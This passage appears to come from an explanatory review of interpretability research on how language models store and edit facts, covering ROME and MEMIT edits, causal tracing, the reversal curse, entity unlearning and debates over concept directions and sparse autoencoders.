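The other hypothesis is that the early layers of the stack act like a hash function, which turns similar inputs into unrelated outputs. They would give every full name a code nearly perpendicular to all others, even those of names that share a part. Later layers would then link these codes to facts. This avoids the problem with Michael Duncan, because his code would be nearly perpendicular to both Michael Jordan's and Tim Duncan's. A "baseball" neuron could then use the sum of all baseball players' codes as its reading weights.

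The pure hashing hypothesis is also false. Probes for the athlete's sport became more accurate fairly smoothly across the layers, though with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. Hashing doesn't depend on knowledge of athletes, so if the early layers only hashed names, probes shouldn't detect the sport until the later layers. The early layers also wrote larger vectors for known names than for unknown ones, which pure hashing wouldn't do.

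A weaker version may be right. The team found that the MLP layers' outputs departed from the equation with the four names by 60 to 70 percent of the amount that would break it completely. One neuron in layer 5 also responds more to baseball players than to other athletes and makes "baseball" more likely. Fixing it at its average raised the model's prediction error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron isn't specific to baseball, since it also responds to the word "External" in the heading "External Links".

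The team thinks it mostly failed to explain how the lookup works, and says the weaker hashing hypothesis is very hard to refute. It narrowed the location of the athletes' sports to five layers but could not find the particular weights that store Jordan's sport. That makes it harder to remove one athlete's link to a sport without affecting others.

### Other ways to arrange a lookup

Some models divide the work between attention and MLP layers differently from Pythia. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early MLP layers have the most influence on recall in GPT-2 XL and a small Llama model, but that early attention layers have more in models based on Qwen. The attention layers had more influence even for names with only one token, so they aren't just combining the parts of a name. This result is hard to reconcile with the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B,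 which are MLP neurons, unless those neurons depend heavily on the output of the attention layers before them.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The researchers disrupted recall and then restored the original activations in selected components. Restoring attention in layer 0 gave a recovery score of 0.238. Restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 gave 0.781, although no single MLP layer scored above about 0.03. Restoring both the attention and the MLP layers gave 0.943. As in Pythia, early attention and a group of MLP layers do the lookup together.

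Ravfogel and colleagues showed that a model doesn't always need MLP layers to store facts. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 invented subjects, with up to 16 relations. Every answer was one of 4,096 possibilities, or 12 bits, so 16 facts about a subject came to 192 bits. When training could adjust the subjects' vectors, 128 dimensions were enough for the model to learn all the facts. Linear maps could then extract all of a subject's attributes from its vector, before the MLP layer had run.

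The MLP layer in these models only selected the requested attribute. To confirm this, the researchers froze the layer, invented new facts and gave the subjects new vectors to match. The frozen layer answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training. When the researchers made the vectors too small to hold all the attributes, around 80 percent of the errors were attributes of the right subject for the wrong relation, like giving a person's birthplace when asked for their occupation.

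They also trained models with random, fixed vectors for the subjects. Because training could not change these vectors, the models had to store the facts in their other weights. Linear maps extracted nothing from the vectors, and the models needed 512 dimensions to learn all 16 relations. The same kind of network can therefore store facts in the weights that supply a subject's vector or in the weights that read it, depending on which of them training can change.

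Pythia can't store Jordan's sport in the vector for a single token, because so many people share his first or last name. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of real models may build vectors that combine a subject's attributes, particularly when the name has several tokens. In Pythia, MLP layers 2 to 6 seem to do this for athletes' sports.

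## Changing a fact by changing the weights

Google DeepMind's team could not find the individual weights that link Michael Jordan to basketball in Pythia, but researchers can still test whether a fact depends on certain weights by changing them and asking the model again. In the hand-built network, swapping two neurons' writing weights changed the answer for Jordan's sport to baseball. Trained models don't have such tidy neurons, so Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one fact at a time. They tested it mainly on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers.

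### Tracing a fact to a layer

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" first uses a procedure called causal tracing to find the activations that matter most for recalling a fact. The procedure runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal. In the second, random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle" usually makes the model miss the answer, "Seattle". The third run uses the same noise but restores one activation vector to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored vector must contain information that the rest of the model can use to produce the answer.

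Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of these points. Restoring the outputs of several consecutive MLP layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject at the end of its name. They also conjectured that any one of these layers could store any fact.

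### The three steps of an edit

ROME changes a single matrix W, which contains the writing weights of all the neurons in one MLP layer. The layer's output is W*k*, where *k* is the list of the neurons' activations. Instead of giving each neuron its own key and value, Meng and colleagues treat the whole list of activations as the key and the layer's output as the value. An edit has three steps:

1. Choose the key. Run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random pieces of text, record the neurons' activations at the last token of the name, and average them. The result is *k*\*.
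2. Find the value. Search for a vector *v*\* that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalizes changes to how the model continues "[subject] is a", to preserve what kind of thing the subject is.
3. Update the matrix so that *k*\* produces *v*\*.

The third step needs no search, because there is a formula for it:

new W = W + Λ (C⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ

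Λ = (*v*\* − W*k*\*) / ((C⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

Λ is the difference between the desired output and the current one, divided by a number chosen so that the edited weights produce exactly the desired output for *k*\*. C is a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, that records which neurons tend to be active together. The added matrix has rank one, so it only takes the dot product of the incoming key with C⁻¹*k*\* and adds that multiple of Λ to the output.

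Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its output has entries for basketball, baseball and golf. Jordan's key is (1, 0) and produces (1, 0, 0). Babe Ruth's key is (0.6, 0.8) and produces (0, 1, 0). To turn Jordan into a golfer, the edit must add (−1, 0, 1) to his output. A crude edit would multiply this vector by the dot product of the incoming key and Jordan's key, then add the result to the layer's output. Jordan's output would be right, but Ruth's key has a dot product of 0.6 with Jordan's, so Ruth's output would become (−0.6, 1, 0.6), which wrongly includes some golf.

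The matrix C⁻¹ prevents this. If these are the only two keys, C⁻¹*k*\* is (1, −0.75), which has a dot product of 1 with Jordan's key and 0 with Ruth's. The edit then changes Jordan's sport without affecting Ruth's output. A real layer responds to many more keys than it has neurons, so the formula can only minimize the total disturbance.

The edit doesn't change the neurons' activations or the vector that enters the layer at the end of the name. Any difference in the answer must therefore come from the new writing weights.

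### Pierre Curie becomes a physician

In one edit, Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL the false fact that Pierre Curie's area of work was medicine. Before the edit, the model wrote that he often collaborated with his wife, Marie Curie, on radiation research. Afterwards, it named his collaborator as Joseph Lister, "a fellow physician". Given the opening "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie", it added that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit had not mentioned Lister or vaccines, so they must have come from the model's other associations with medicine. The model still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, the same mistake it had made before the edit.

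To measure this on a larger scale, they compiled thousands of false facts and edited each one into a fresh copy of the model. The table shows how often the model preferred the intended answer, which is the new answer for the edited fact and the old answer for neighbouring subjects, for which it is still true.

| Model | Edited fact | Same fact, reworded | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
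| GPT-2 XL before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL after ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J before editing | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J after ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Ordinary training on the new fact also changed the answer, but it reduced the score on neighbouring subjects to 40.4 percent in GPT-2 XL and 10.3 percent in GPT-J. ROME was much more precise but still had side effects. Volunteers found its text somewhat less fluent than text from a more cautious form of training. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) later found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that single ROME edits raised the perplexity of GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text from 17.8 to an average of 44.5, meaning the model predicted ordinary text much less well. A few edits ruined the model completely. The same kind of edit hardly affected a newer Llama model.

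Many later methods build on this one. MEMIT, by some of the same researchers, edits thousands of facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. *MuEdit* (2026) explains that ROME forces the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT only makes the error small.

### Editable in one place, stored in another

Meng and colleagues' edit does not by itself show that Pierre Curie's profession was stored in the layer they changed. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact to particular MLP layers and then edited it in several layers. If an edit works by replacing the stored fact, it should work best in the layers identified by tracing.

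Tracing results barely predicted whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but an edit somewhere in layers 4 to 9 could still change them.

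The correlation may be weak partly because ROME almost always succeeded. In every layer tested except the last, it achieved on average more than 96 percent of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, and when they erased or strengthened a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percent of the variance.

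They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers contribute. In the hand-built network, for example, someone could leave both neurons alone and add a neuron in a later layer that responds to Jordan by subtracting 1 from basketball and adding 1 to baseball. The stream would change from (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0), which represents Jordan as playing baseball, even though the original neuron would still store the fact that he plays basketball.

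Holmov and colleagues found evidence of such overriding in real edits. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed about 35 times as much to the new answer's score as it normally contributes to the correct answer's. Later attention layers also contributed much more than usual, while later MLP layers changed little. The model gave the edited facts an average probability of 0.87, compared with 0.045 for the original facts before editing. If the edits had swapped one stored fact for another of similar strength, these contributions and probabilities would have stayed closer to their usual levels.

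They also trained a single mask on 3,000 edits to set a small share of the weights in the edited matrix to zero, and tested it on 1,700 other edits. Depending on the model and editing method, the mask removed between 4.5 and 15.3 percent of the matrix, and the model again preferred the original answer in 68 to 82 percent of the test edits. When the mask was active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent.

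The mask was trained on other facts, so it can't have supplied the ones in the test. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress knowledge instead of overwriting it, but the mask alone doesn't establish this. An edited matrix is the old matrix plus an addition, so removing the addition would bring back the old fact even if the edit had perfectly replaced it at that layer. The unusual strength of the new signal is better evidence that the edit overrides the old fact.

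A successful edit therefore shows that the edited weights receive enough information to identify the subject and that they can change the answer. It doesn't show that the old fact was in those weights. The vector entering the layer may already have contained it, since a strong enough "medicine" signal would outweigh an existing "physicist" component.

### Removing weights instead of adding to them

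If removing a few weights makes the model lose one fact and little else, that is better evidence that the fact depended on those weights. Christensen and Smith (2025) tried this on GPT-2 small in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They used a method that splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, each with one reading direction and one writing direction. Training adjusts the pieces so that they add up to the original matrix and as few as possible are needed to reproduce the model's output on any given text.

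Christensen and Smith decomposed the model using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Of the 96 active pieces, three in the first MLP layer were each specific to one athlete. One was active at "Woods", and the other two at "obe" (the end of "Kobe") and "Bryant". When they removed the directions corresponding to one athlete's pieces from the original model, the right sport became much less likely for that athlete, with little effect on the other athlete or on 100 unrelated facts. For Bryant, the largest effect required removing both pieces, possibly because "Kobe" alone suggests basketball.

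The experiment also illustrates the difference between where a fact can be edited and where it is stored. Causal tracing suggested that the sport could be edited anywhere from the first MLP layer to the sixth. But when Christensen and Smith zeroed the entire output of the layer where editing worked best, the model still completed the sentence about Bryant correctly. They take this as conclusive evidence that the fact isn't stored in that layer. The result shows that the model doesn't need the layer to complete the sentence, but the layer could still contain a second copy of the fact, because other layers often compensate when one is missing.

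It is also uncertain whether the three pieces contain the link to the sport. The piece at "Woods" could instead help GPT-2 small combine the parts of Tiger Woods's name, as the first two layers of Pythia do. If so, removing it should also damage recall of his other attributes, such as his nationality. Christensen and Smith don't report testing this, and two athletes are too few for general conclusions.

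### Facts that work in one direction

After losing the link from Woods to golf, the model could still complete "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods". If the damaged piece had contained the only link between Woods and golf, the model should have failed on both prompts.

Meng and colleagues had noticed the same asymmetry in their edits. Editing a fact about the Space Needle doesn't change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so changing a fact in both directions takes two edits. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". They used invented celebrities, who could not have appeared in the models' earlier training data. As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes, some training texts always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey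 Through Time'", and others always put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne".

If facts are in reading and writing weights, one would expect recall to work in only one direction. In the hand-built network, Jordan's direction activates the neuron that writes basketball. But if the stream starts as (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), with only basketball present, neither neuron is active and the network retrieves no athlete. Storing the reverse fact would require another neuron, with reading weights for basketball and writing weights for Jordan.

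An overlap between two concept directions has no such asymmetry, because a dot product is the same in either order. If the Rosalind Franklin direction has a component of 0.48 along "chemist", the "chemist" direction has a component of 0.48 along Franklin's. If learning that Barrington directed a film simply moved the directions for Barrington and the film closer together, a text about the film should also make Barrington more likely.

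This argument is evidence against a biography made of overlaps between fixed directions, but it has limits. The best weights for reading a concept can differ from the concept's direction, so a symmetric overlap can have asymmetric effects. "Name a chemist" also has many correct answers, although only one person composed "Abyssal Melodies". And the argument isn't evidence against activation vectors that hold many facts. A model could write ten facts about Woods into the vector at the end of his name, and they would still be of no use in a prompt that doesn't contain the name.

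Storage in weights doesn't have to be one-way, either. In the network of Jets and Sharks from an earlier section, connections carried activation both from a man to his properties and from the properties back to him. A language model, by contrast, learns to predict the next word, so a text that names Barrington first gives it no practice in producing her name from the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the reversal curse partly to this training objective. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. They explain that the problem persists even with trillions of words of training text because most facts are rare.

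### Removing everything about one person

Removing a person from a model should take many changes if each fact about them has its own entry in the weights, but disabling a single key might be enough if all the facts depend on it. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing the Obama neuron disrupted most of the recall that Yona and colleagues tested, but only while the intervention lasted. Researchers working on entity-level unlearning try to make the removal permanent, so that the model behaves as if it knew nothing about the person.

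In *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) extended MEMIT to make models unlearn facts about people. For each person, they collected facts from Wikidata, turned them into prompts and added reworded versions. For each prompt, they computed a key at the last token of the name and a change to the model's activations that made an answer like "unknown" more likely. They penalized differences between the results of these changes, then combined the changes into one weight update for each edited layer.

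With about 70 prompts per person, the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on questions about the target fell from 79.6 to 15.9 out of 100 across 100 people. MEMIT without the penalty reduced it only to 26.6. Han and colleagues argue that separate edits can point in conflicting directions and leave some facts intact. The benefit of a common direction suggests that facts about one person share something an edit can target. But more prompts generally removed more knowledge, so a few edits weren't enough. The 70 prompts also don't correspond to 70 separately stored facts.

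The edits also damaged knowledge of related subjects, lowering the score from 90.7 to 72.2. In a test that removed knowledge of five people one after another, removing Bruce Lee lowered recall about Jackie Chan from 0.79 to 0.57 before the edits had targeted Chan. Removing Chan then lowered recall about the next person on the list from 0.76 to 0.26. We would expect this if facts about different people share weights. General abilities hardly changed.

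How much of the knowledge survived depended on how the researchers asked for it:

| Type of question | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 0.718 | 0.092 |
| Fill in the blank | 0.668 | 0.122 |
| Question in another language | 0.456 | 0.230 |
| Reverse question | 0.880 | 0.296 |
| Multiple choice | 0.759 | 0.300 |

Guessing probably accounts for part of the multiple-choice score. The score in other languages is harder to dismiss because the model kept half of it. The edited model often said that it couldn't find or verify the information. A model can decline to answer while still storing the facts, as with the "can't answer" features in Claude. But the edited model also did worse on a test of whether it retained training texts about the person, which suggests the edit did more than make it decline to answer.

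The model kept about a third of its score on reverse questions, which go from a fact to the person, compared with an eighth on simple questions. This fits one-way storage, because the edits used keys taken from the person's name. But strictly one-way storage should have left reverse questions that don't contain the name unaffected, and their score fell by two thirds. This may be because the keys for a person's films or colleagues overlap with the person's own key, so the same update changes what those keys retrieve.

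## Are directions arbitrary labels? Fixed token codes and the thousand-animals example

If a concept direction is only a key, any vector should work, provided it differs enough from the others and the weights have learned to respond to it. In an ordinary model, training shapes the directions and the weights together, so it is hard to tell whether the directions had to be the way they are. Researchers can learn more by fixing arbitrary vectors in a model and training everything else.

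### Sixteen bits for every token

A language model normally starts from a table with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each vector identifies its token, and because training adjusts the vectors, tokens with similar uses can end up with similar vectors. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (Bochkov, 2026) replaces the table with fixed codes that only identify the token.

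The vocabulary had 49,152 tokens, so each code needed sixteen binary digits. Token 5, for example, is 101 in binary, so its code is (1, 0, 1, 0, …, 0), with the lowest digit first. Bochkov repeated each code 128 times to fill a stream of 2,048 dimensions. The codes depend on how the tokenizer happened to number the tokens, and training could not change them.

Simple readers can get very little from such a vector. Leaving out normalization, whatever a component's reading weights are,

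score(token 3) = score(token 1) + score(token 2)

because the vector for token 3 is exactly the sum of the other two. The names of animals are scattered across the numbering, so no choice of reading weights is likely to pick them out. This is the problem that Pythia has with Michael Jordan's name, and the model again needs nonlinear neurons to solve it.

Bochkov trained five models with 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. One had an ordinary learned table and another had the plain codes. The remaining three each changed one thing about the model with plain codes:

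- Scrambled codes: each digit of the new code depends on at least four digits of the old one, which changes which tokens have digits in common.
- Extra layer: the model has 25 layers instead of 24, which uses about two thirds of the parameters saved by removing the table.
- Rescaled codes: the codes are as long as learned vectors typically are at the start of training.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests. HellaSwag requires choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, LAMBADA requires predicting a passage's last word, and PIQA requires solving everyday physical problems.

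| Test | Learned table | Plain codes | Scrambled codes | Extra layer | Rescaled codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.79 | 52.40 | 51.44 | 52.85 | 53.34 |
| LAMBADA | 47.72 | 42.75 | 42.29 | 42.85 | 44.52 |
| PIQA | 72.69 | 70.51 | 71.16 | 70.46 | 71.49 |

Random guessing would score 25 percent on HellaSwag and 50 percent on PIQA, so the models with fixed codes had clearly learned to use them. Meaning therefore doesn't have to be in the input vectors. But the learned table scored 1.2 to 6.4 points higher on all three tests, and more training didn't close the gap. On LAMBADA, its lead over the plain codes grew from 3.3 points about halfway through training to 5.0 at the end.

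A likely reason is that similar vectors let the model apply what it learns about one token to others. If "dog" and "wolf" have similar vectors, weights that respond to one also respond to the other. With fixed codes, the early layers first have to compute this similarity. Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformers likewise needed more dimensions when their subject vectors were random and fixed.

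Scrambling changed each score in the table by less than one point, so it hardly mattered which tokens had digits in common. The length of the codes mattered more. A plain code with eight 1s has a length of 32, while a learned vector starts training with a length of about 0.9. Shortening the codes to that length raised the LAMBADA score by 1.8 points, possibly because what the early layers add has little effect on very long vectors. But shortening didn't help on every test Bochkov ran.

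Each large model was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. In a separate study of smaller models, with three runs of each kind, the plain codes had a slightly better average perplexity than learned tables (2.36 versus 2.44, where lower is better), but runs of the same kind differed from each other by more than that. All the models also had a trained *output* table with a vector for every token, so they still had some learned word vectors. All five large models did about as well as guessing on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, so the experiment shows little about how arbitrary codes affect the recall of facts.

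The experiment's main limitation as evidence about concept directions is that the fixed codes enter the model before the first layer. In the middle layers, trained weights both write and read the directions. The models were therefore free to arrange those directions by meaning, and the results for learned tables suggest they would benefit from doing so.

### A vector outside its own model

Fixed codes work because training adapts the weights to them. The same codes should be useless to weights that have adapted to different vectors. Copying a concept direction from one model into another would test this, but it is often impossible. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that the activation vectors of two models can have different numbers of dimensions and different axes, so a direction from one can't be used directly in the other.

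Li and colleagues avoided this problem by having the sending model transmit only the index numbers of words instead of vectors. The receiving model then looks up its own direction for each word. To find the direction for "red", they ran the receiving model on a message containing "red" and on the same message with "unknown" in its place, and subtracted one activation vector from the other. They averaged the difference over twelve such pairs.

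In one scene, the sender reads that one block is green and made of gold, and another is red and made of steel. In a second version, the blocks swap colors but not materials. The receiver has to identify the green block and the gold block in both versions, so it can't succeed by always naming the same block.

No experiment tested sending raw vectors, so the results don't show how badly that would work. Compared with using the receiver's directions, letting the receiver read the same words as ordinary text worked about equally well in the two largest models and up to 14 points better in smaller ones. Copying in the receiver's own activation vectors from reading the facts made a difference of at most 4.5 points. For something as simple as a block's color, one fixed direction was nearly as useful at that layer as a whole activation vector.

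The direction was much less useful for landmarks. When the receiver had to work out which object was in Greece, it succeeded 87 to 97 percent of the time if it read "Meteora" as text, compared with 24 to 64 percent if it got the direction. Landmark names have several tokens, but the receiver gets only one direction, taken from the last token, so the direction may be a poorer key than the name itself.

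The messages about colors and materials were only about 20 bytes long because both models had already learned the words. Neither model needed any information about the other's directions.

A direction can lose much of its effect even when it is only moved to another layer of the same model. Li and colleagues added directions at three middle layers of Qwen3-32B, spaced a tenth of the model's depth apart. The model succeeded in 99 percent of scenes when each layer received directions fitted to it, but in 54 percent when all three received the directions fitted to the middle one. Correcting the lengths of those directions raised the rate to 61 percent. Two other models showed no such drop, but they rarely succeeded with either kind of direction.

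A direction that is no longer useful for the task may still be readable by other weights. When the researchers added a word's direction in late layers, the models could no longer connect the color to the right block, but the addition still raised the score for that word's first token more than for nearly any other word on the list. The output weights could therefore still read the word from the direction, although the weights that would have linked it to an object no longer could.

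Another test varied the coefficient, giving each object its true color at full strength and the other object's color at half strength. Qwen3.5-27B succeeded in 95 percent of these scenes, compared with 41 percent when it read the strengths as printed numbers. It did better still when the text used words like "probably" and "unlikely". This fits the interpretation that a coefficient sets how strongly a concept is represented, since the coefficient determined which color prevailed but not what the colors were.

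### Translating directions

Researchers can also translate directions from one model to another. They run both models on the same text and fit a matrix M and a constant vector that turn model A's activation vectors into approximations of model B's. A direction *d* in A then becomes M*d* in B. A probe needs a translation in the opposite direction. If N and *b* turn B's vectors into A's, a probe with weights *w* in A gives

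*w* · (N*x* + *b*) = (Nᵀ*w*) · *x* + constant

for a vector *x* from B. Nᵀ*w* is therefore a probe for the same property in B.

In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), a direction translated from one model to another could make the second model answer in another language without being instructed to. This worked well for some languages, particularly more common ones, but less well for instructions about formatting. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted its map to the vectors that two models use to score output tokens. Directions translated from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters then reduced toxic text in one with 8 billion, mostly much as the larger model's own directions did.

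If each model had placed its directions at random, a linear map couldn't translate one model's directions into the other's, just as no formula could convert one town's telephone directory into another's if the towns had assigned numbers independently. A linear map is completely determined by where it sends as many independent vectors as the space has dimensions, so it can't send each of millions of directions to an arbitrary destination. Translation does work, which is evidence that the models arrange at least some concepts in similar ways. So although the coordinates are arbitrary, as the rotation argument implies, the relative positions of the directions are not. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* adds that a successful transfer shows what a direction does in the second model, not that the two representations are identical.

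However, geometric patterns need careful controls. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found that randomness can produce results similar to those of a prize-winning paper on how models arrange concepts. For example, two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so we learn little about two concepts from finding that their directions are at right angles.

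### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Lucius Bushnaq, who co-wrote that warning, has also proposed an example in which one direction is both a key and a description. It is a thought experiment, not a finding about a real model. Suppose a language model has directions for a thousand animals, all within a fifty-dimensional part of its activation space. Fifty attribute directions, such as size, furriness and length of tail, span the same part. Every animal direction is then a weighted sum of attributes:

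elephant = a₁(size) + a₂(furriness) + a₃(tail length) + …

Some of the model's circuits read the animal directions. For example, one might respond to "elephant" by retrieving a fact about elephants. Other circuits read the attribute directions. A circuit that connects furry animals with allergies needs only the furriness direction, not separate weights for each animal. The model may also use the same size direction for houses and economies. Some weights therefore use the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read the elephant's attributes from it.

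The two uses interfere with each other, but only slightly. If the elephant direction has length 1 and the attribute directions are perpendicular, the squares of its fifty coefficients add up to 1. If the coefficients are all about the same size, each is roughly

1/√50 ≈ 0.14

or −0.14. Suppose a text is about a tiny elephant, and the model represents "tiny" by subtracting one unit of size. A neuron that reads "elephant" then gets 1 − 0.14 = 0.86 instead of 1, so it still responds. A neuron that reads size gets −1 + 0.14 = −0.86, so the elephant still counts as small.

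Adding attributes increases the interference. Seven attributes that all conflict with the elephant direction would subtract about 0.99 and leave the neuron almost no signal. If their signs were random, the total interference would typically be about 0.37. With dot products, the number of features that can safely be active at once therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions. This matches the *k*² in Garg and colleagues' formula from the first section. They note that decoders not restricted to dot products could work with far fewer dimensions, on the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*).

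In such a model, the "elephant" direction is typically no closer to its own attributes than to another animal. Two random directions in fifty dimensions also overlap by about 0.14. A researcher who compared directions two at a time might not notice that the elephant direction is made entirely of attributes.

The example also makes it hard to write an activation vector as a weighted sum of directions. The elephant vector can be described as one unit of "elephant" or as a mixture of fifty attributes. If the sum includes both, with the coefficients that the circuits read, it comes to twice the vector. Halving every coefficient corrects the total, but then the coefficients no longer match what the circuits read.

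Choosing one of the two lists doesn't solve the problem either. In a diagram based on animals, the circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections. In a diagram based on attributes, every circuit that retrieves a fact about elephants has fifty. Bushnaq therefore thinks there may be no single list of directions that makes the whole model simple to describe. He expects such cases to be common, because a model contains many circuits and there is little reason for them to share one list. Circuits can still exchange information through a shared vector if each reads a different part of it.

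### Does the model have a concept of an elephant?

Several readers objected that if "elephant" is only a sum of attributes, the model has no separate notion of an elephant. It couldn't combine "elephant" with arbitrary attributes, or distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. They argued that to do either, the model would need a label for each animal that is nearly perpendicular to the attributes.

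One of them imagined training the model further on how many points each animal's name is worth in Scrabble. The model might store the score as a new attribute. New circuits would then recognize elephants by the old attributes plus the score, while old circuits would still use only the old attributes. With a separate label for elephants, the old and new circuits would share something one could call the model's concept of an elephant.

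Bushnaq accepts that his model can't give an elephant arbitrary attribute values, but neither can a model with random directions, because interference limits how many attributes can be active at once. Within that limit, adding an attribute works, as it did for the tiny elephant. A rabbit described as cute is represented as slightly cuter than the word "cute" alone would make it, because the rabbit direction already includes some cuteness. He doesn't find this strange, since human associations seem to work in a similar way. On the Scrabble example, he replies that further training can also shift an ordinary elephant direction, so that old circuits read the old version and new circuits read the new one.

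He adds that the example holds even if animals are more than their attributes. The model could have a hundred dimensions, with fifty for attributes and fifty in which each animal has a random component. This component serves as the label his critics asked for, and the two kinds of circuits still need different lists.

The revised version is more realistic for facts about individuals. If two obscure chemists had the same attributes, they would have the same vector in the original version, and no weights could retrieve different birthdays for them. A model that stores such facts must use part of each direction as a label. The label also makes the attributes harder to read, because it takes up part of the direction's length and leaves smaller coefficients for them. Such a direction would be partly a label and partly a short description, like the Franklin direction with a "chemist" component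 from an earlier section.

### Features of the data and features of the model

Finding attributes in a direction doesn't show that the model uses them. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that this is a general problem for methods that analyze each layer's activations in isolation. These methods look for directions that describe the activations as briefly as possible. The essay distinguishes such directions from the model's features, meaning the ones that give the simplest diagram of how the whole model computes its output.

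Suppose a network receives two numbers and treats them as independent, but in all the data the pairs happen to lie on a complicated curve. The activations will lie on a curve too. An analysis of the activations would find that curve, although none of the network's weights use it. In the same way, the directions for the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz could be close because the same texts often mention both, without any later weights depending on that closeness.

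An analysis can also miss structure that the model does use. Imagine a layer that represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, while later layers read color and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder can describe each object with one direction, such as "red square", or with two, "red" and "square". It will use one, because training rewards using few directions per object. In other cases, separate directions are more compact. If three colors and three shapes can be active at once, describing every combination takes nine directions, but describing colors and shapes separately takes six. In either case, the autoencoder's most compact description needn't match what later layers read.

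A layer's own calculations can also leave traces that no later weights use. For example, ten neurons might together approximate the square of a number, with writing weights that use only one direction in their ten-dimensional activation space. The other nine dimensions vary with the input, so they can look meaningful, but they have no effect on the rest of the network.

Some evidence suggests that sparse autoencoders don't simply discover a model's own list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 directions shared only 30 percent of them. An older design gave more consistent results. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the directions are a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete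 list of what the model uses. In Bushnaq's example, two autoencoders could differ like this and both be right if one found animals and the other found attributes.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) makes a related criticism of how researchers label directions. A summary of the passages that activate a direction is only correlational, because it doesn't describe what changes in the model's computation when the direction is active. The paper proposes also describing directions by their connections to the model's weights.

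One objection from readers of the Apollo essay was that researchers can test whether the model uses a direction by turning it up or removing it, as Templeton and colleagues did with the Golden Gate Bridge. Someone replied in the discussion that it is often unclear what effect to expect. Changing a direction close to the one the model uses would also have much the same effect, so the test could confirm the wrong direction.

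Another reader thought the exact list matters less than whether people can understand it. Someone who knows how a model responds to red squares and red circles can work out how it responds to red things in general. The essay's defenders replied that the same is true of the raw neuron activations. They contain everything the model uses, but a researcher still has to study the later computation to learn which combinations matter. The objector agreed but still thought human-readable concepts were a much better starting point than raw numbers.

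The essay recommends using information from several layers or from the weights, as Christensen and Smith did when they split GPT-2 small's weight matrices into pieces. Transcoders, which are trained to predict a layer's output from its input, are a step toward this, but the essay acknowledges that they have similar problems. If a layer only rotates the points on an unused curve, a transcoder will still find the curve. The essay's defenders also agree that they have no conclusive argument, and say this is why the title only says "may be doomed".

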